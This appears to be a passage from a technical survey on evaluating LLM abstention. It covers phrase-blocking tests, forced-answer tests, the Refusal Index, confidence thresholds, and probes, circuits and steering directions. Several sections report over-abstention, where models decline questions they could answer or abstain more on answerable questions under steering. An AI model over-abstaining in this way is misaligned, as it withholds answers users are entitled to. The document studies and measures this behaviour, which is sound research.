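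To investigate a collapse, the tester could run the same questions again and let the model abstain by choosing a digit, as GPT-4o did in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. If most of the 40 lost abstentions return, the block had probably removed the model's usual way of abstaining. But offering another way to abstain can itself cause abstention, as Ling and colleagues and Rath both found, so the tester also has to offer it on questions the model should answer and check that abstention doesn't rise there too.

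If the lost abstentions don't return, a learned phrase becomes a more likely explanation, but the model might also just be bad at using the digit. The accuracy of the 40 new answers is further evidence, because abstentions that turn into correct answers were probably unnecessary. These are forced answers, though, so checking their accuracy requires separate controls for guessing.

### Why a longer list doesn't solve the problem

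With a longer list of blocked phrases, fewer abstentions survive only because the tester forgot a synonym, but more disappear because the model has no way left to decline. A longer list also disrupts more ordinary answers. For example, a thorough list would include "no record", which also occurs in "No record of the battle survives, but most historians date it to 1274".

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* involved a similar choice about which tokens to count as opening an abstention. Its main list has 17 tokens that it treats as unambiguous, and an expanded list adds 7 that can begin either an abstention or a real answer. Blocking only the tokens on the main list would miss some abstentions, while blocking the expanded list would interfere with some answers.

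NoWait shows how easily a list of blocked words can block unrelated ones. Its 17 keywords include "but", "any", "other" and "now". The program expands the list to every token that contains one of these strings, and the researchers then remove unreasonable matches by hand, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh". Without this manual step, the rule would also block "Germany", which contains "any", and "know", which contains "now". A list meant to stop a model from reconsidering its work would then also stop it from writing "I don't know".

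Researchers may also use different lists under the same name. When *ThinkBrake* (2025) compared NoWait with another method, it used a list of 8 keywords that left out "any", "now" and eight others from the original. Results from two such lists aren't directly comparable, and retention rates won't be either unless testers publish their lists.

It is better to test several lists, each containing the one before, than to look for one ideal list. The next table extends the invented example. Its last column counts the replies that became worse or unreadable among the 180 ordinary questions that the model answered without a block.

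| Blocked phrases | Abstentions that survive (of 140) | Answers damaged (of 180) |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", in every spelling | 128 | 2 |
| 40 common abstention phrases | 90 | 6 |
| The same 40, and any reply that begins with "I" | 31 | 44 |

None of these rows gives the model's true retention rate. The first shows that the model rarely depends on one exact phrase. The second shows that it depends more on a familiar group of phrases, and that blocking them does little damage to its ordinary answers. The third is much harder to interpret, because a block that damages a quarter of the ordinary answers could also prevent well-founded abstentions. If a tester extended the list to cover every possible way of declining, retention would be zero for any model, and the experiment would test only forced answers.

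## Whether abstention follows what the model knows

Forced answers show what a model would have answered if it had not abstained. To collect them, a tester asks a set of questions with abstention allowed, then disallows abstention and repeats the questions the model declined. If the model abstains when it lacks the answer, its forced answers should be wrong much more often than the answers it gave when abstention was allowed.

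### The forced-answer test

Suppose a model gets 1,000 questions. It abstains on 300, and when forced to answer them, it gets 240 wrong. It answers the other 700 and gets 210 wrong.

| Group | Questions | Wrong | Error rate | Error rate if abstention were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained, then forced | 300 | 240 | 80% | 45% |
| Answered | 700 | 210 | 30% | 45% |

The model gets 450 of the 1,000 questions wrong, so random abstention would give an error rate of about 45% on both the questions it declined and those it answered. The actual gap between the two error rates is 50 points, with a standard error of about 3. The gap would be the same whether the model declined the 300 questions in one stock sentence or in 300 different ones, provided the tester recognised every abstention.

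The test also measures over-abstention, because 60 of the 300 forced answers (20%) are right. On open questions, such as who won the Rosenblatt Award, few of these would be lucky guesses. If the questions had four answer options, however, guessing alone would get 25% right, so a score of 20% would not be evidence of hidden knowledge.

The second prompt should drop the offer to abstain and otherwise change as little as possible. It should also start a new conversation and give no hint that the question has an answer, unlike Ling and colleagues' rerun of "Unknown" replies. Rerunning the answered questions with the second prompt is a useful check, since a new prompt can change accuracy on its own.

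### Comparing models that abstain at different rates

A model that withholds answers at random makes fewer errors, simply because it gives fewer answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, therefore compare models only at the same answer rate. They write the error rate among answered questions as

error rate = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

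Here c is the share of questions answered, and r₀ is the starting model's error rate when it answers every question. G_dis is the share of declined questions that the starting model got wrong. G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. The invented example has no further training, so G_ans is 0 and the formula gives 0.45/0.7 − 0 − (0.3/0.7) × 0.8, or 30%. Random abstention would lower G_dis to 0.45 and raise the result to 45%.

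The formula distinguishes improvements in abstention from improvements in answers. Zhang and colleagues applied it to TruthRL, a training method that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. For comparison, they took the starting model without TruthRL training and used a separate program to withhold its least confident answers. Across three models and three datasets, the starting model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions that the TruthRL-trained model declined. It had been wrong on 84.6% of those withheld by the separate program when the program measured confidence by how far repeated answers disagreed in meaning, but only 59.5% when it used the probability of the answer's tokens.

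On average, TruthRL still made fewer errors than the best outside program, because training had also improved its answers. A lower error rate after abstention training therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has become better at recognising what it doesn't know.

### The Refusal Index

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, propose a score that should stay the same when a model abstains more or less often. For each question i, let r_i be the probability that the model refuses and w_i the probability that it is wrong. The Refusal Index is Spearman's rank correlation between them:

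Refusal Index = correlation(rank of r_i, rank of w_i)

The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if refusals and errors are unrelated. A negative value means the model tends to refuse the questions it is more likely to get right. The index depends only on how the questions rank by likelihood of refusal and of error, so a model can become more likely to refuse every question without changing its index.

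Pan and colleagues' definition of w_i, taken literally, counts a refusal as an error, which would automatically create a correlation between refusals and errors. They avoid this by estimating w_i from forced answers.

#### Estimating it in two passes

A tester normally sees one reply per question and can't observe the probabilities. Pan and colleagues therefore run two passes. In the first, the model may refuse by writing "UNANSWERED". In the second, they repeat only the refused questions and tell the model to always answer. They can then count right and wrong answers separately for the questions the model first refused and those it answered, which gives the same four counts as the invented example.

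The estimate treats each question as having two hidden scores, one for refusal (Z_R) and one for error (Z_W). Both follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is ρ. The model refuses if Z_R is above a threshold τ_R, and is wrong if Z_W is above a threshold τ_W. The observed refusal rate r and error rate μ fix these thresholds:

τ_R = Φ⁻¹(1 − r) and τ_W = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

Φ⁻¹ is the conversion written as z in the formula for d′. Each value of ρ then predicts how many questions the model should both refuse and get wrong. A program finds the ρ that makes the four observed counts most likely, and converts it into a rank correlation:

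Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

This way of linking two variables through correlated normal scores is called a Gaussian copula. In the invented example, r is 0.30 and μ is 0.45. If refusal and error were unrelated, 13.5% of questions would be both refused and wrong. The observed share is 24%, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.69 and a Refusal Index of about 0.68.

Suppose a new prompt makes the same model more cautious, so that it refuses 600 questions without any change in ρ. The copula predicts these results:

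| Measure | 300 refusals | 600 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on refused questions | 80% | 64% |
| Error rate on answered questions | 30% | 16.5% |
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 49% | 33% |
| Refusal Index | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The model is no better or worse at telling which questions it knows the answer to, but a tester who looked only at the answered questions would think it had improved, and one who looked only at the refused questions would think it had become worse.

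#### Results from 16 models

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025, counting Qwen3-32B twice because they ran it with and without written reasoning. They used five datasets, two of which, SimpleQA and PreciseWikiQA, ask for facts from memory. The other three come from FaithEval, which supplies a text that lacks the answer, contradicts itself or supports a false statement. Questions in the first two FaithEval sets have no correct answer, so they mixed these in equal numbers with PreciseWikiQA questions.

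The stability test used four first-pass prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees. Each prompt contained ten worked examples, zero to six of which ended in "UNANSWERED". The next table shows how much each score varied across the prompts on SimpleQA, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean and averaged over five models.

| Score | Variation |
|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 0.39 |
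| Correct answers, out of all questions | 0.31 |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 0.19 |
| F-score, which combines the last two | 0.22 |
| Correct answers minus a penalty for errors and other answers | 0.47 |
| Refusal Index | 0.09 |

The index was much more stable than the other scores, although less so for Gemma-3-12B (0.23). Gemma's published index of 0.25 lies outside its 95% interval (−0.07 to 0.19), so one of these figures is probably wrong.

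On SimpleQA, the two Claude models had the highest index, at 0.52, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 0.12. A model could have a high index while answering few questions correctly. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 93% of the questions and answered only 2% correctly, while GPT-4.1 refused 6%, answered 34% correctly and had an index of 0.28. The index also correlated at 0.85 with a more compute-intensive measure, for which Pan and colleagues asked each question 100 times and counted the refusals.

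The claim that the index ranks models consistently is less convincing. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between rankings across eight settings, the index scored 0.47, compared with 0.25 for random values and 0.87 for the plain rate of correct answers. With the effects of accuracy and refusal rate removed, the index ranked models more consistently than the other scores did, but a model's rank still depended heavily on the test.

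#### What the estimate assumes

Under the copula, a model always refuses questions above a fixed threshold and never refuses those below it. Pan and colleagues sampled replies at a temperature of 0.7, which makes refusal partly random. A model might refuse 31% of the questions it would get wrong and 29% of those it would get right. Its ranking is perfect, so the index as defined is 1, but the two passes would show almost no relationship between refusal and error. The estimate therefore measures both whether the order is right and how strongly refusal depends on error. That is arguably more useful to a tester, but it differs from the index as defined.

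Pan and colleagues also compared the Gaussian copula with three alternatives and found that it fitted best on average. This is weak support, because once the refusal and error rates are fixed, the four counts leave only one number to fit, and any copula flexible enough to match it fits perfectly. The index's stability across prompts is better evidence, because a badly wrong copula would tend to give a different index at each refusal rate.

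The two passes must also measure the same knowledge. When a model answered a question under each of two prompts, its answers were either both right or both wrong more than 90% of the time. This suggests that the prompts mainly changed how readily the model refused.

#### Why it still needs a scorer

Wording affects the index less than it affects an abstention rate, because using a stock phrase at random doesn't improve a model's score. The tester still has to decide which replies count as refusals. Pan and colleagues' program first searches for the exact "UNANSWERED" marker, and GPT-4o-mini then grades the remaining replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

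Scorer errors can push the index in either direction. If the scorer mistook a random 60 of the 300 abstentions in the invented example for wrong answers, the index would fall from 0.68 to about 0.60.

Refusals in the second pass are a bigger problem. Pan and colleagues grade them as incorrect, so a persistent refusal habit could look like self-knowledge. If a model abstains at random on 300 questions and refuses again on 100 of them when told to answer, all 100 count as errors, along with about 90 of the other 200. Its forced error rate is then 63% instead of 45%, and its index is about 0.26 instead of zero, close to the 0.27 published for GPT-4.1-mini. Pan and colleagues say most models rarely refused in the second pass, but testers should report these refusals separately and recalculate the index without them.

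### Does low forced accuracy show genuine uncertainty?

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* reports that models were much less accurate when forced to answer questions they had declined than when they chose to answer. In its system, a searcher collects documents and a generator either answers from them or writes "unknown". On average over seven question sets, Qwen3-8B was right on 53.84% of the questions it chose to answer and 10.94% of those it was forced to answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 47.72% and 12.89%. Forced answers were less accurate on every set for both models.

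The researchers conclude that the abstentions reflect genuine uncertainty about whether the evidence is sufficient. The results do rule out random abstention, which would have given similar accuracy in both groups. As with GPT-4o's digit 5, the model abstained selectively even though "unknown" was its only way to abstain.

Establishing whether the model was uncertain is harder. During training, the generator received a full point for writing "unknown" whenever no document contained the correct answer, even if it had learned that answer in earlier training. This encouraged it to recognize sets of documents without an answer. A separate program that checked the documents for a suitable name or date might decline many of the same questions, and forced accuracy on those questions would be low too.

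The generator could also learn to decline whenever irrelevant documents are present. To prevent it from declining too often, the researchers added irrelevant documents to training examples that contained the answer. Without these examples, it declined more questions that it had enough evidence to answer. A good further test would remove only the sentence with the answer and keep the question and the amount of irrelevant text the same.

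Qwen3-8B also failed to abstain on most of the questions it got wrong. Its average accuracy with abstention disabled was 47.2%, which implies that it had declined about 15% of the questions when allowed to abstain. Those questions would account for only about a quarter of all its errors. On MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, only 27.86% of the answers it gave were right. These figures somewhat understate its accuracy because the scoring required an exact match with a reference answer.

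### Knowing the answer, or knowing that a question is hard

A gap in error rates can arise even if a model has no self-knowledge, because some questions are hard for almost every model. Seo and colleagues showed that a small program can predict many of a model's errors from the questions alone.

Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to write "I don't know" when its estimated chance of being right was below a stated threshold, and trained a control version on estimates made for a different model. If the first version had learned to recognise its own gaps, it should have chosen when to abstain better than the control did. It did no better than the control, or than a rule based on how often other models got each question right. Moon therefore says that the model learned a "difficulty prior" and not self-knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B did choose better after training on its own estimates, although Moon trained it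 only once and tested it on 500 questions.

The forced-answer test can include a similar control without any training. The tester groups questions by how many other models answer them correctly, then compares error rates within each group. For example, half of the other models might correctly name the winner of each of two awards. If a model declines the question it would get wrong and answers the one it would get right, its abstention depends on something more specific than general difficulty.

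### Whether abstention follows a stated threshold

If a model has a usable estimate of its chance of being right, it should be able to adjust how sure it must be before it answers. Moon's prompts offered 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t points for an abstention. A model that is 70% sure should therefore answer when t is 0.5 and abstain when t is 0.75. Raising t can turn answers into abstentions, but it should never turn abstentions into answers.

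The 12 main model versions, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, often broke this rule. Without the extra line that named "I abstain" as a reply, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points. Models declined at one threshold and answered at a higher one on an average of 13.5% of questions, and the worst version did so on 40.1%. Decoding was greedy, so random sampling can't explain these reversals, but the stated threshold might have changed the models' confidence.

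With the extra line, abstention stayed above 90% at every threshold, but the models tended to answer the questions they were more likely to get right. At a threshold of 75%, they answered about 9% of the questions. Their forced answers to those questions were right 85% of the time, compared with 47% for the whole set, which implies about 43% for the questions they declined. A large gap in forced accuracy between answered and declined questions can therefore occur together with severe over-abstention.

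The models could have answered many more questions at a lower threshold. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true, converted the probability of "true" into an estimated chance of being right, and applied the threshold outside the model. At a 50% threshold, this method answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy, while the models answered 7% when they decided for themselves. The conversion did not always transfer to new questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA at a 75% threshold, the method scored worse than abstaining on every question.

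#### Supplying the probability

Moon tested whether the models lacked a good estimate of their chance of being correct or failed to use one. The prompt gave the model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct and the threshold, then asked whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Some versions' decisions also depended on their own confidence, so the test doesn't completely isolate the use of the threshold.

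Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did better, at 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. Larger models can respond more strongly. Moon cites a case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, abstained more as the threshold rose. At 75% and 90%, all four still scored worse than a model that always abstained would have.

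Training helped only partly. After OLMo 3 learned from examples at thresholds of 50% and 90%, it answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. A version trained at four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose. But in both versions, abstention depended on the prompt's wording. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions answered at 75% from 1% to about 94% in the first version, and from about 6% to 93% in the second.

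#### Two ways of coding the same replies

These results depend on which replies count as abstentions. For the same 200 replies from one reasoning model, OLMo 3 RL-Zero General, a judge model produced the 20% abstention rate mentioned earlier and a phrase rule produced the 1% rate. The rule counted replies with words such as "not sure" in the first sentence, while the judge counted replies that neither gave the correct answer nor contradicted it, even without an explicit abstention. Moon did not resolve the difference for this model.

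The same problem affected the 12 main versions. Without the extra line, the judge and the rule both found an abstention in 12.7% of replies, and the judge alone found one in another 7.7%. On 240 replies that people had checked, the judge agreed with the final labels 97.1% of the time and the rule 83.8%. However, the judge's definition of abstention is broad and can include replies that were cut off at the length limit. An early version of SmolLM3 appeared to abstain on more than 70% of questions, but 99% of its replies had hit that limit.

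Whether abstentions are identified by a judge or a phrase rule can reverse a conclusion. Moon measured how much more often models answered when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. The average difference was +6.2 points with the judge and −3.2 points with the phrase rule. A forced-answer test has the same weakness, because which questions count as abstained depends on the scorer.

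### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

Forced answers work only for questions that have a correct answer. If a question has none, any answer the model gives is wrong, so adding many such questions to a test can widen the gap without showing that the model knows which facts it lacks.

Wagner found that a model's confidence in its answer poorly predicts whether the question can be answered. Five models answered questions from SelfAware, and Wagner measured their confidence from the probabilities of the tokens they produced. A simple classifier used this confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones, and answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Wagner also used confidence to separate questions with sound premises from those with false ones in CREPE, the set of real users' questions mentioned earlier. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

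| Model | Right or wrong answer | Answerable or not | Sound or false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

The models' confidence was high for right answers, and about equally low for wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions. A model that abstained whenever its confidence was low would avoid many errors on ordinary questions, but it would have almost no way to tell a false premise from a sound one. The models got only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions right, so the figures in the first column are fairly uncertain.

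A model's confidence is sometimes lower on unanswerable questions. In Wagner's test, Gemma's confidence separated invented countries from real ones with an AUROC of 0.90, probably because the invented names were unfamiliar. Asking a model directly whether it could answer also worked well on SelfAware for Gemma (0.88) and Llama (0.81), but less well for the Qwen models (0.61 to 0.66). On the false premises in CREPE, no direct question scored above 0.67 for any model.

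An instruction to look for false premises made the models object more often without making them much better at choosing when to object. Under an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B never explicitly challenged a false premise. When the prompt told it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises and 57% of the sound questions. Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions, so it was slightly worse than chance at telling them apart. A test with only false premises would still have shown a large improvement for both models.

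## What internal measurements add

The tests described so far rely on what a model writes or on the probabilities of its tokens. With an open model, researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for every token. In Qwen3-4B, each list has 2,560 numbers. The components of each layer (attention heads and MLP blocks) read these lists and add to them, and the final list determines the score of every possible next token.

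A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. A tester could record the activations at the end of each of 1,000 questions, label the questions by whether the model's forced answers were right, and train the probe to predict the labels. If the probe also predicts the labels of new questions, the activations contain information about whether the model can answer. A tester may not be able to detect this information from the wording alone, because Models A and C both write "I don't know" either way.

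An intervention changes the activations while the model runs. The tester can remove a component's output, scale it, or add a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the activations (called steering). If the model then answers a question it used to decline, the decision to decline depended on something the intervention changed.

### A circuit defined by opening words

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* searched for the components that determine whether a model answers or abstains. It covered ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from five families. The unanswerable questions had no known answer, came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, or lacked one of the documents needed to answer them.

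The researchers measured each decision before the model wrote anything:

margin = highest score of any answer token − highest score of any abstention token

The abstention tokens are the 17 openings mentioned earlier, such as "I" and "Unfortunately", and every other token counts as an answer token. A negative margin means the model leans toward abstaining. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81.

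To find the components responsible, the researchers gave each candidate a gate that could scale its output from 0 to 1. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They also pushed all the gates open in one run and closed in another. The components whose gates resisted this pressure formed the circuit, which made up between 2.0% and 11.8% of each model's components.

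The researchers call components "commitment-promoting" if their gates stayed open under pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if their gates stayed closed under pressure to open. Commitment-promoting components tended to occur in earlier layers. They conclude that a model builds up a tendency to answer, which later components often fail to overturn.

The table shows the effect of tripling the output of each kind of component, averaged over the ten models.

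| Components amplified | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Abstains on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting | 58.2% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting | 80.3% | 41.5% |

Both interventions worked in the expected direction, but they hardly changed discrimination, which stayed between 37 and 39 points. In signal detection terms, d′ stayed at about 1.0 to 1.1 while the criterion moved from about 0 to 0.30 or −0.32. Amplification therefore changed how readily the models abstained but did not make them better at choosing when to abstain.

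Removing components had less consistent effects. Without the abstention-promoting components, 17.1% of all test questions changed from abstention to answer and 7.8% from answer to abstention. But Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini account for most of that difference. In the other eight models, the averages were 9.2% and 9.5%, so removal caused about as many abstentions as it prevented.

The labels can also mislead, because they depend on how a component's effect differs between the two kinds of question. In the paper's example, a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones counts as abstention-promoting, even though it pushes the model towards answering in both cases.

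Removing the commitment-promoting components did more damage to the models' ability to separate the two kinds of question, lowering the margin's AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.07 when equally many random components were removed. This is good evidence that these components affect the margin, but the margin measures only opening words.

### Why the definition may be circular

If a researcher defines abstention by its opening words and then searches for components that affect this measure, some of those components may only help produce the words. This is especially likely with this method because it measures each component's contribution along the line between one answer token and one abstention token. A component that only made "I" more probable would count as affecting the decision to abstain.

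The researchers built the token list from 1,000 separate unanswerable questions. They ran all ten models on these questions and collected the first tokens of replies that matched standard abstention patterns. Two annotators then read each token with the ten that followed it and judged whether it began an abstention or an answer. They agreed 98.3% of the time.

To check the margin, the researchers let the models write full replies and labelled these as abstentions or answers. The margin agreed with the labels in 97.6% of cases. Most of the disagreements were replies that began like an answer but became an abstention partway through.

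This shows that the opening usually predicts the rest of the reply, but the labels for the full replies also came from pattern matching. If a model replied "Leopards don't have wings" to a question about winged leopards, both methods would probably count it as an answer, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the error. The check also used unmodified models. The results for amplification and removal come from the margin alone, so they don't show how often the modified models would have abstained in full replies.

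The researchers repeated the search with three other token sets. One used 8 to 15 tokens from each model's own replies, and the others expanded the list to 24 and 36 tokens. The circuit's average share of components stayed between 5.1% and 5.4%, and the AUROC after removing the commitment-promoting components changed by at most 0.008.

These tests make it unlikely that the result depends on a few rare tokens. They don't remove the circularity, because all four token sets share the most common openings, and the researchers say this is why the result is stable. A stricter test would leave "I" out of the set used to locate the circuit, then check whether changing the circuit affects abstentions that begin with "I". The researchers acknowledge that their tokens may not cover all abstentions.

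There is some evidence that the circuit contains more than a preference for certain words. A small classifier trained on the components' contributions distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 81.4% accuracy, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin and 69.4% for a classifier trained on random components outside the circuit. It also reduced abstention on answerable questions from 32.0% to 12.7%.

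However, the comparison didn't include a classifier trained only on the words of the questions, and Wagner found that such a classifier could do well on SelfAware. The circuit classifier was most accurate (92.3%) on the questions with no known answer, where the wording could help most because there was no passage to check. The study also leaves out questions that have an answer the model doesn't know, so it covers only part of epistemic abstention.

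### Directions from matched questions

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built pairs of questions that differ only in the part that should cause abstention, instead of defining abstention by a response's opening words. In one pair, the questions are who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel. In another, the first question is when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out, and the second omits "2006" so that it could refer to more than one film. A third type replaces a harmful request with a harmless one.

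For each type, the researchers took 64 pairs and calculated:

direction = average activations when abstention is right − average activations when an answer is right

They scaled the direction to a length of 1 and added or subtracted a multiple of it while the model processed other questions. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, then classified each reply as an abstention or not.

In the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, adding the directions for ambiguity and missing knowledge increased abstention, and subtracting them reduced it. Random directions of the same size had no clear effect. Directions from matched pairs worked better than directions from unrelated sets of questions, where differences in style and topic can affect the average.

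The judge could recognise abstentions that a list of opening words would miss. In one example, Qwen3-4B first gave a date for an unspecified bill about the Pledge of Allegiance. With the ambiguity direction added, it wrote that there were several bills and asked which one the user meant. This reply suits an ambiguous question and would be hard to explain as a memorised "I don't know", but it is only one selected example.

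Adding the directions also increased abstention on answerable questions. Steering, like amplifying parts of the circuit, can therefore make a model more likely to abstain without improving its judgement of when to do so. The knowledge pairs also don't show whether the direction represents a check for a missing fact or an unfamiliar name. A stronger test would use real people and books that one model knows and another doesn't, so that one model should answer and the other should abstain on the same question.

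The researchers tested only two small models, and their test questions came from the same process as the pairs they used to calculate the directions. We can't tell whether the directions would work on ordinary users' questions.

### What knowledge and safety refusals share

A model could use the same internal process for every refusal and give different reasons afterwards. Son and colleagues tested this with their 213 matched sets, each containing a knowledge question, a safety request and an answerable version of each. They studied three models before and after extra training on both kinds of refusal.

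The change in activations between an answerable question and a knowledge refusal resembled the change between a harmless request and a safety refusal. The cosine similarity between the two changes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, peaked at 0.70 to 0.79 in the early to middle layers. Features specific to knowledge refusals separated the two types of refusal sharply only in the final layers.

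Son and colleagues converted these directions into token scores to see how they affected the output. The shared direction made words such as "sorry" and "regret" more likely and "yes" and "sure" less likely. The difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". The researchers suggest that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why.

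That fits the data, but the shared part could also be preparation to write a refusal. The researchers kept only sets on which all six models refused the prompts they were meant to refuse and answered the others, so every refusal prompt in the analysis led to a refusal. The activations could therefore differ because the model recognised a problem, because it was about to write "I'm sorry", or both.

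The steering test has the same weakness. Adding the directions generally increased measured refusals, but the scorer searched for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry". A direction that makes "sorry" more likely will tend to raise that score even if it does little else. However, some steered replies gave a different reason, which a higher likelihood of "sorry" alone can't explain.

A probe trained on safety refusals classified the knowledge questions with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge questions classified the safety requests with only 58% to 63%. Son and colleagues attribute this difference to safety refusals relying more on the shared process. The knowledge probe may instead have learned to detect invented names, which would not help it classify safety requests about real targets.

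Itai and colleagues found much less overlap. At the most effective layers, the cosine similarity between their knowledge and safety directions was 0.19, although that is well above the range of about ±0.02 for random directions. The two studies used different models, questions and selection rules, so the size of the shared component is uncertain. Some overlap in function seems likely, because when Itai and colleagues subtracted the safety direction, Qwen3-4B stopped saying that it couldn't recall a film character and invented an actress for the part.

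### Measurements that survive rewording

If an internal measurement tracks uncertainty or correctness, it should still work when the wording changes. *Dr. No* tested this by rewording the "Unanswerable" option in questions about images. With the same steering settings, the balance of accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions improved by 3.3 to 3.6 points with every wording. The intervention therefore didn't depend on the exact word "Unanswerable", although it could still have favoured any option with that meaning.

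In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used rewording to test probes that distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They gave 11 models questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, along with right and wrong answers. The probes separated the two with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97.

The control for Qwen2-7B used five versions of each answer, the original and four that added "The answer is:", "To be precise,", "In other words," or "Simply put," to the front. In the part of the activations that best separated right from wrong answers, the variance between answers was 17.4 times the variance between versions of the same answer (4,223.64 versus 242.80). A probe trained on the original answers also scored 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions.

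These results show that changing the opening had little effect on the probe. They are much weaker evidence that it would handle a real paraphrase equally well, because all four changes leave the answer intact and the probe reads the activations at the last token, which is the same in every version. Different answers have different words and often different last tokens, so some of the large variance between them could also come from wording. A better set would include both "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "Canberra is Australia's capital city".

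A probe could pass a real paraphrase test on questions from one dataset and still depend on the kind of question. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on three other datasets, the average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66. Training on several datasets raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five larger models in the comparison.

### Information the model may not use

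Suppose a probe predicts with 90% accuracy whether Model C knows an answer, even after thorough rewording. This would show that the activations contain information about what Model C knows. But Model C abstains on a random 60% of questions, so the information has no effect on its abstentions.

A probe's accuracy may also come mostly from information in the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with classifiers that used only features of the prompt. The probes outperformed these classifiers by 7.4 percentage points when predicting whether a model would refuse or invent an answer, but by only 2.4 points when predicting whether its answer would be correct. The prompt's text alone was enough to predict with about 94% to 95% accuracy whether a question concerned events after the model's training data ended, because the question usually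 mentioned the year.

The 7.4-point advantage doesn't show why the model abstains. The model's late activations produce the refusal, so they must contain some information about it, and a probe can use that information just as well whether the refusal comes from habit or uncertainty. The same applies to Ling and colleagues' finding that "Unknown" became more probable mainly in the last layers.

Erasing information from a model's activations and then retesting only the probe doesn't show whether the model uses that information. Cho and colleagues removed the direction that separated right from wrong answers, and the probe's AUROC fell to about 0.5 in five models. This shows that the probe needed the direction, but to learn whether the model did, they would have had to let it write replies with the direction removed.

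Steering Qwen2-7B from one end of the correctness direction to the other changed its error rate by 9.1 points, compared with less than 1 point for random directions. The direction therefore influenced the model's answers, but the experiment didn't measure whether it influenced abstention.

The signal that best predicts errors may also differ from the one that controls whether the model abstains. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* illustrates this with three models.

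The 2026 study trained a probe to recognise questions for which none of six answers was correct. The probe distinguished uncertain errors from confident ones only moderately well, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.71, compared with 0.69 to 0.87 for the entropy of the first token. When the researchers steered the models, abstention rose more on uncertain errors than on confident ones, in every model and at every steering strength. Steering therefore helped less with confident errors, where users have the least warning that the answer is wrong.

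To show that a model uses its knowledge when it abstains, a tester has to change the internal signal and measure the full replies. One way is to copy the candidate signal from a question the model can answer into a matched question it can't. If the signal causes abstention, the model should stop declining the second question, even though it still lacks the answer and will probably invent one. Copying in the other direction should make it decline a question it can answer. The effect should also appear when the model abstains in unfamiliar words or by choosing a digit, and it should be much larger than the effect of copying an unrelated signal of the same size.
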